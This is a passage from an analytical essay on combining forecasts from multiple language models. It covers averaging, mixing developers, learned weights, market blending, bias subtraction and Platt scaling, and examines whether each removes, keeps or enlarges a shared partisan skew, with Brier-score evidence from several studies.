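Averaging sixteen forecasts is clearly better than using one, but adding more will hardly help, and the skew makes up a growing share of the remaining error. Removing the skew from a single forecast would lower its error to 100, nearly as good a result as averaging it with 15 more forecasts. Either improvement would lower the Brier score by less than 0.004.

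Suppose two forecasters have the same spread and correlation as before, but biases of +6 and −6. Each has an expected squared error of 136 alone. Their average has no skew and an expected squared error of 80, compared with 116 for two forecasters who both lean +6. But adding a third forecaster with a bias of +6 upsets this balance and brings back a skew of 2 points.

The gain in accuracy doesn't reveal which of these cases applies. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an identity that holds for any set of forecasts $p_i$ with average $\bar p$ and any outcome $y$:

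$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2$$

The last term measures how much the forecasters disagree, and it equals the amount by which the average forecast's error is smaller than the typical forecaster's. Opposite political leans increase it, but so does random disagreement among forecasters who all lean the same way. Anyone can calculate it before the outcome is known, so it can't show whether the average is too high or too low.

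### Twelve models in 2023

In an early test of a crowd of language models, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked 12 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, about 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament. They asked each model three times and took the median of all the answers. This median had a Brier score of 0.20, slightly worse than the 0.19 for the median of the tournament's 925 human forecasters. The difference was well within chance, but 31 questions were only enough to rule out gaps larger than about 0.08. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the models' median.

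The models' forecasts averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. Luck could easily move the share of events that happened by nine points, so it is uncertain how strongly the models tend toward yes. Spiro's later study found that newer models from three developers also erred toward yes. Averaging more than 1,000 forecasts was enough to cancel random mistakes, but it couldn't cancel a tendency that most of the models shared. It wouldn't cancel a shared partisan lean either.

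### Fifteen models against a prediction market

The median is only one way to combine forecasts. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, compared several rules using 15 models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The initial set had 208 resolved questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Many had resolved before some of the models' training data ended, so Douven added 46 newer questions and formed a set of 94 that resolved after every model's training cutoff. The models could not search the web.

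Two of the rules learned how to combine the models from 160 earlier questions. One was a logistic regression, which gives each model a fixed weight, and the other was a small neural network. These are the scores on the clean set:

| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.343 |
| Ordinary average | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

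Douven emphasises that both learned rules beat every individual model and every simple average. But the neural network did worse than answering 50% every time, and the logistic regression did only slightly better. Most of the improvement over the ordinary average could therefore come from less confident forecasts.

Douven also found a much simpler formula that scored 0.243. It subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and passes the difference through a logistic curve. Douven takes this as a strong sign that the gain comes from a few models whose errors complement each other. However, the formula can't produce a forecast below 27% or above 73%, so it would have scored fairly close to 0.25 even if the difference between the two models were unrelated to the outcomes. The learned rules have better evidence in their favor. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, they gave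 the first a higher probability about 63 to 66% of the time, while the ordinary average did so only half the time.

Leakage made the larger models look much better than they were. On the initial 208 questions, the average of the five small models had a Brier score 35.8% higher than the average of the ten larger ones, but on the clean set the gap was 8.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions that resolved before its training data ended, but on only 44% of the later ones. An average of models that have memorised the same results can score well on those questions without being as accurate on new ones.

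Douven then compared each model with Manifold's price on the date that model's training data ended. The models' Brier scores were 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's. The ordinary average of all 15 models' forecasts scored 0.266, twice the market's 0.132 in August 2025.

The comparison with the average favors the market more than it seems to. Twelve of the 15 models had cutoffs in January 2025 or earlier, so market prices reflected at least seven more months of news. About three quarters of the questions had also resolved by August, so the market "forecast" for them was its closing price. GPT-5.4 offers a fairer comparison, because only 27 of the questions had resolved by its cutoff in September 2024. The market still had a real advantage there, scoring 0.204 to GPT-5.4's 0.347.

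### How strongly models err together

The formula shows that averaging helps less when $r$ is high, but $r$ is difficult to measure. Spiro concluded from an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors that the three were equivalent to only about 1.3 independent models.

But shared luck could produce a correlation that high by itself. Suppose luck moves the outcomes with a standard deviation of 40 points, and each model adds an entirely independent mistake of 20 points. The correlation between the models' errors would be

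$$\frac{40^2}{40^2 + 20^2} = 0.80$$

even though $r$ in the averaging formula is zero.

Comparing groups of models on the same questions is more informative, since luck affects every group. Li and colleagues measured the correlation between models' squared errors on 1,152 Polymarket questions. It averaged 0.75 between pairs of Claude models, was 0.56 between the two Qwen models, and averaged 0.53 between a Claude and a Qwen model. This suggests that mixing developers adds some diversity, but the Qwen models were also older and weaker, which could explain part of the difference. Only 48 of the questions were political, and Li and colleagues give no separate correlation for them. Nobody else appears to have published one for political forecasts.

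Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of luck because their answers are already settled. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 such questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. These questions tested knowledge, but if forecasts follow the same pattern, averaging across companies' models will help less as models improve.

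Highly correlated errors also limit ensembles without language models. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), the American COVID-19 forecasting ensemble would have had 97% less error than its members if their errors had been unbiased and independent. The actual improvement was 34%, which is what the averaging formula gives for a large, unbiased group whose errors have a correlation of about 0.65.

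### Repeating one model or mixing several

The simplest ensemble is repeated runs of one model. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that individual runs were unstable, partly because a search could miss an important fact, and that a plain average of independent runs was hard to improve on. A language model asked to read all the forecasts and settle on a final number gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than the average.

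Repeated runs of a model share the same training, so averaging them keeps the model's lean. The poll predictions from 2024 are the closest to a direct test. Averaging each model's answers over seven days did not remove the overestimate of Kamala Harris's favourability. Averaging across developers would not have removed it either, because all nine configurations, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, overestimated it.

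Averaging forecasts from different models can still be more accurate than averaging repeated forecasts from one model. Aitchison and colleagues tested five models on 113 Metaculus questions and tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among them. The best combination used two forecasts from an open-weight OpenAI model that had received extra training in forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Replacing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination on the same questions they used to score it, so these effect sizes are rough.

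Grok 4's forecasts could differ from the others for many reasons unrelated to party. The Metaculus questions included, for example, whether Discord would announce plans to sell shares to the public. In the forced-choice voting test, a later Grok model mostly recommended Republicans and a GPT model mostly recommended Democrats, but that test measured preferences, so it doesn't show that averaging the two models' forecasts would produce a balanced one.

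A model's developer may also be a poor guide to how differently it reasons from other models. In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 25 models' written reasoning on 350 questions about mathematics, science, planning and similar subjects. They sorted the models into three groups by how similar their reasoning was and took the most typical model from each. On two forecasting benchmarks, a vote among these three beat a vote among all 25. Picking the most dissimilar models did not consistently help.

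That last result doesn't fit easily with *When is a crowd wise?* (2014), a theoretical study that concluded that the best person to add to a group is the one most different from the rest. The two results may concern different kinds of diversity, since models that reason differently about mathematics can still make the same forecasting errors. For the same reason, a team chosen for diversity won't necessarily be politically balanced.

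Another option is to let the models talk to each other. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), describes an experiment in which discussion made forecasts more accurate in groups of different models but not in groups of identical ones. If all the models in a group lean the same way, none of them is likely to produce an opposing argument.

### Adding people or market prices

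Showing a model human forecasts can improve its own, but simply averaging the two may work better. Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd and let them revise their answers. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. A simple average of the human and model forecasts scored 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2, both significantly better than the revised forecasts.

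A weak model can also improve a strong outside forecast. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, combined four open-weight models with forecasts from markets, human crowds and statistical methods on 4,974 questions. With one model, the combination has the form

$$h = g + \lambda(f - g)$$

where $g$ is the outside forecast, $f$ the model's forecast and $\lambda$ the weight on their disagreement. The model is useful if the outside forecast tends to be wrong in the direction the model indicates. The best model alone had a Brier score 25% worse than the outside forecasts, but the combination improved on those forecasts by 3.35%, from about 0.076 to 0.073. The models' contribution roughly halved when they saw the outside forecast before answering. Tiwari and colleagues also found that the models contributed more in markets with few traders, which is where many smaller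 political races end up.

*AIA Forecaster* reports a similar result on 1,610 prediction-market questions about politics, economics and technology. The system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, but a combination of the two beat both.

None of this shows what happens to a partisan skew. If the model and the market both lean 6 points toward the Democrats, the lean cancels out of $f - g$, and the combination still leans 6 points for any value of $\lambda$. If they lean in opposite directions, some value of $\lambda$ will cancel the skew, but it may not be the one that gives the best Brier score.

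People do not necessarily lean the opposite way either. Spiro compared the models' average errors with those of human forecasters in five subject areas. Before ChatGPT's release, the models and the people both averaged about 25 points too high on technology and about 7 points too high on geopolitics. Spiro suggests that the models had learned human biases from their training text. But the two sets of averages came largely from the same questions, so the same surprises would have pushed both in the same direction. The human average for technology comes from only 16 questions.

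### Politically balanced crowds

Partisan errors can offset each other in a crowd with equal numbers from each party. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023), a survey of simulations, gives the example of the number of unauthorised immigrants in the United States, which Democrats tend to underestimate and Republicans tend to overestimate. Averaging the two parties' answers would cancel some of the error, but would cancel all of it only if both parties were wrong by the same amount.

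Averaging equal numbers of Republican and Democratic forecasts may not remove the skew, because the two groups' errors may not cancel. Under Republican presidents, the Republicans in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey forecast growth of 3.11% on average and the Democrats 2.68%, so a panel with equal numbers of each would have forecast about 2.9%. If the Democrats' forecasts were unbiased, that panel would still have been about 0.2 percentage points too optimistic.

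Discussion before the forecasts are collected can increase the skew. One simulation described in that survey assumes that people with a stronger partisan bias are influenced less by others. If that's true, discussion among members of one party will move the group toward its most biased members, because the less biased ones will change their forecasts more. Collecting everyone's forecasts before any discussion avoids this.

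Averaging a model's forecasts across partisan personas is an easy way to imitate a balanced crowd, but it can leave the model's skew unchanged. The hypothetical model that leaned +10 as a Democrat and −6 as a Republican would average +2, the same lean it had with no persona.

A prediction market's price, by contrast, is not a simple average of its traders' beliefs. In Crane and Strumpf's model, political bias in the price equals how far the traders' politics differ from the voters' multiplied by how much the traders' beliefs depend on their politics. Both factors are weighted by the money each trader bets, so an unrepresentative crowd can produce an unbiased price if its biggest traders ignore their politics. On Kalshi in 2024, casual traders in Republican and Democratic areas differed by about 7 percentage points in the side they took, but this gap disappeared among the most active traders.

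Crane and Strumpf also contrast professional economists' partisan growth forecasts with Kalshi's markets on inflation and unemployment, which were at least as accurate as a survey of economists. The difference in topics limits this comparison, because the economists who were partisan about growth had shown no general partisan gap on inflation or unemployment.

### Weights and corrections

If all forecasters have the same skew, giving more weight to those with the best records doesn't change it, because the weights still add up to 100%. If their skews differ, this weighting may favor forecasters whose lean happened to match the result of the last election.

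The two hypothetical forecasters above give the Democrat 60% and 40% in every close race, so their plain average is 50%, which is right if the races are really even. In the swing states of 2024, which Trump swept, their Brier scores would have been 0.36 and 0.16. Weighting them in inverse proportion to those scores puts 31% on the first forecaster and 69% on the second. The combined forecast falls to about 46%, a skew of 4 points that the plain average did not have. In the six toss-up Senate races of 2026, all won by Democrats, the weighted forecast would have scored 0.29 and the plain average 0.25.

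Douven, like Tiwari and colleagues, learned weights from earlier questions and tested them on later ones, which is the right procedure. But neither study included a test on elections in which the parties' fortunes reversed. Douven's logistic regression beat the ordinary average on only 46 of the 94 clean questions, so its advantage came from large gains on fewer than half of them.

Nine of the 15 weights in that regression were negative, so a higher forecast from any of those nine models lowered the combined forecast. Negative weights can remove a skew even when all the models lean the same way. If one model leans 8 points toward the Democrats and another leans 4, weighting the first by −1 and the second by 2 gives a skew of $2 \times 4 - 8 = 0$. But these weights also greatly increase noise. With the spread and correlation used earlier, the expected squared error is 260, compared with 116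 for a plain average of the two. If the first model's lean later disappears, the same weights produce a skew of 8 points.

A more direct method is to subtract each forecaster's estimated bias, which worked well for the winner of the IARPA competition. This can remove a shared skew only if the bias estimates come from outcomes or another neutral standard. If they come only from the differences between forecasters, the correction makes the forecasters agree but leaves their average as skewed as before.

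### Pushing the average away from 50%

Models often hedge. The developers of the AIA system give the example of an event with an 85% chance that receives a forecast of 60%. Telling the models not to hedge was largely ineffective, so they adjusted the finished forecasts with a formula known as Platt scaling:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p') = a + k\,\operatorname{logit}(p)$$

When $k$ is greater than 1, high probabilities rise and low ones fall.

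This correction enlarges a shared skew. Suppose a group of models gives the Democrat 56% in an even race, and $k$ is 2. Squaring the odds of 56 to 44 raises the forecast to 62%, which doubles the skew from 6 points to 12. The correction raises any forecast above 50%, whether good evidence or a lean put it there. The constant $a$ doesn't help, because it raises or lowers the probability of every event named in a question, whichever party the event favours.

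Voting has the same effect, but more strongly. If 25 models each give the Democrat 56% in a race that is actually even, all 25 vote for the Democrat. A forecaster would have to remove the lean before the vote or the adjustment, which again requires a good estimate of it.

Making forecasts more extreme doesn't always improve them, even when they aren't skewed. Douven averaged the models' log-odds, which tends to give more extreme forecasts than an ordinary average, and this did worse than the ordinary average on the clean questions. Those models answered from memory after thinking only briefly, and they were probably overconfident rather than too cautious.

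### Which remedies have faced a partisan test

The studies of these remedies almost all use scores that don't record which party an error favours.

| Remedy | Effect on a skew that all members share | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging runs of one model | None | Brier score, and one signed test on poll predictions |
| Mixing developers | None | Brier score and other accuracy scores |
| Adding people or market prices | None, if they share the skew too | Brier score |
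| Weighting by past accuracy | None, if the weights add up to 100% | Brier score |
| Subtracting estimated bias | Removes it, if the estimates are right | Accuracy of combined human forecasts |
| Pushing forecasts away from 50% | Enlarges it | Brier score |

The signed test in the first row compared predicted favourability ratings with polls, so even that test did not involve the probability of an event. Zitzewitz's long-run study tested human markets more thoroughly and found no partisan mispricing.

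The skew of a plain average is exactly the average of its members' skews on the same questions, so researchers can calculate it from those skews without a separate experiment. This rule doesn't hold for medians, votes, learned weights or adjustments that push forecasts away from 50%, so anyone who uses these methods on political questions would have to measure the skew of the combined forecast itself.
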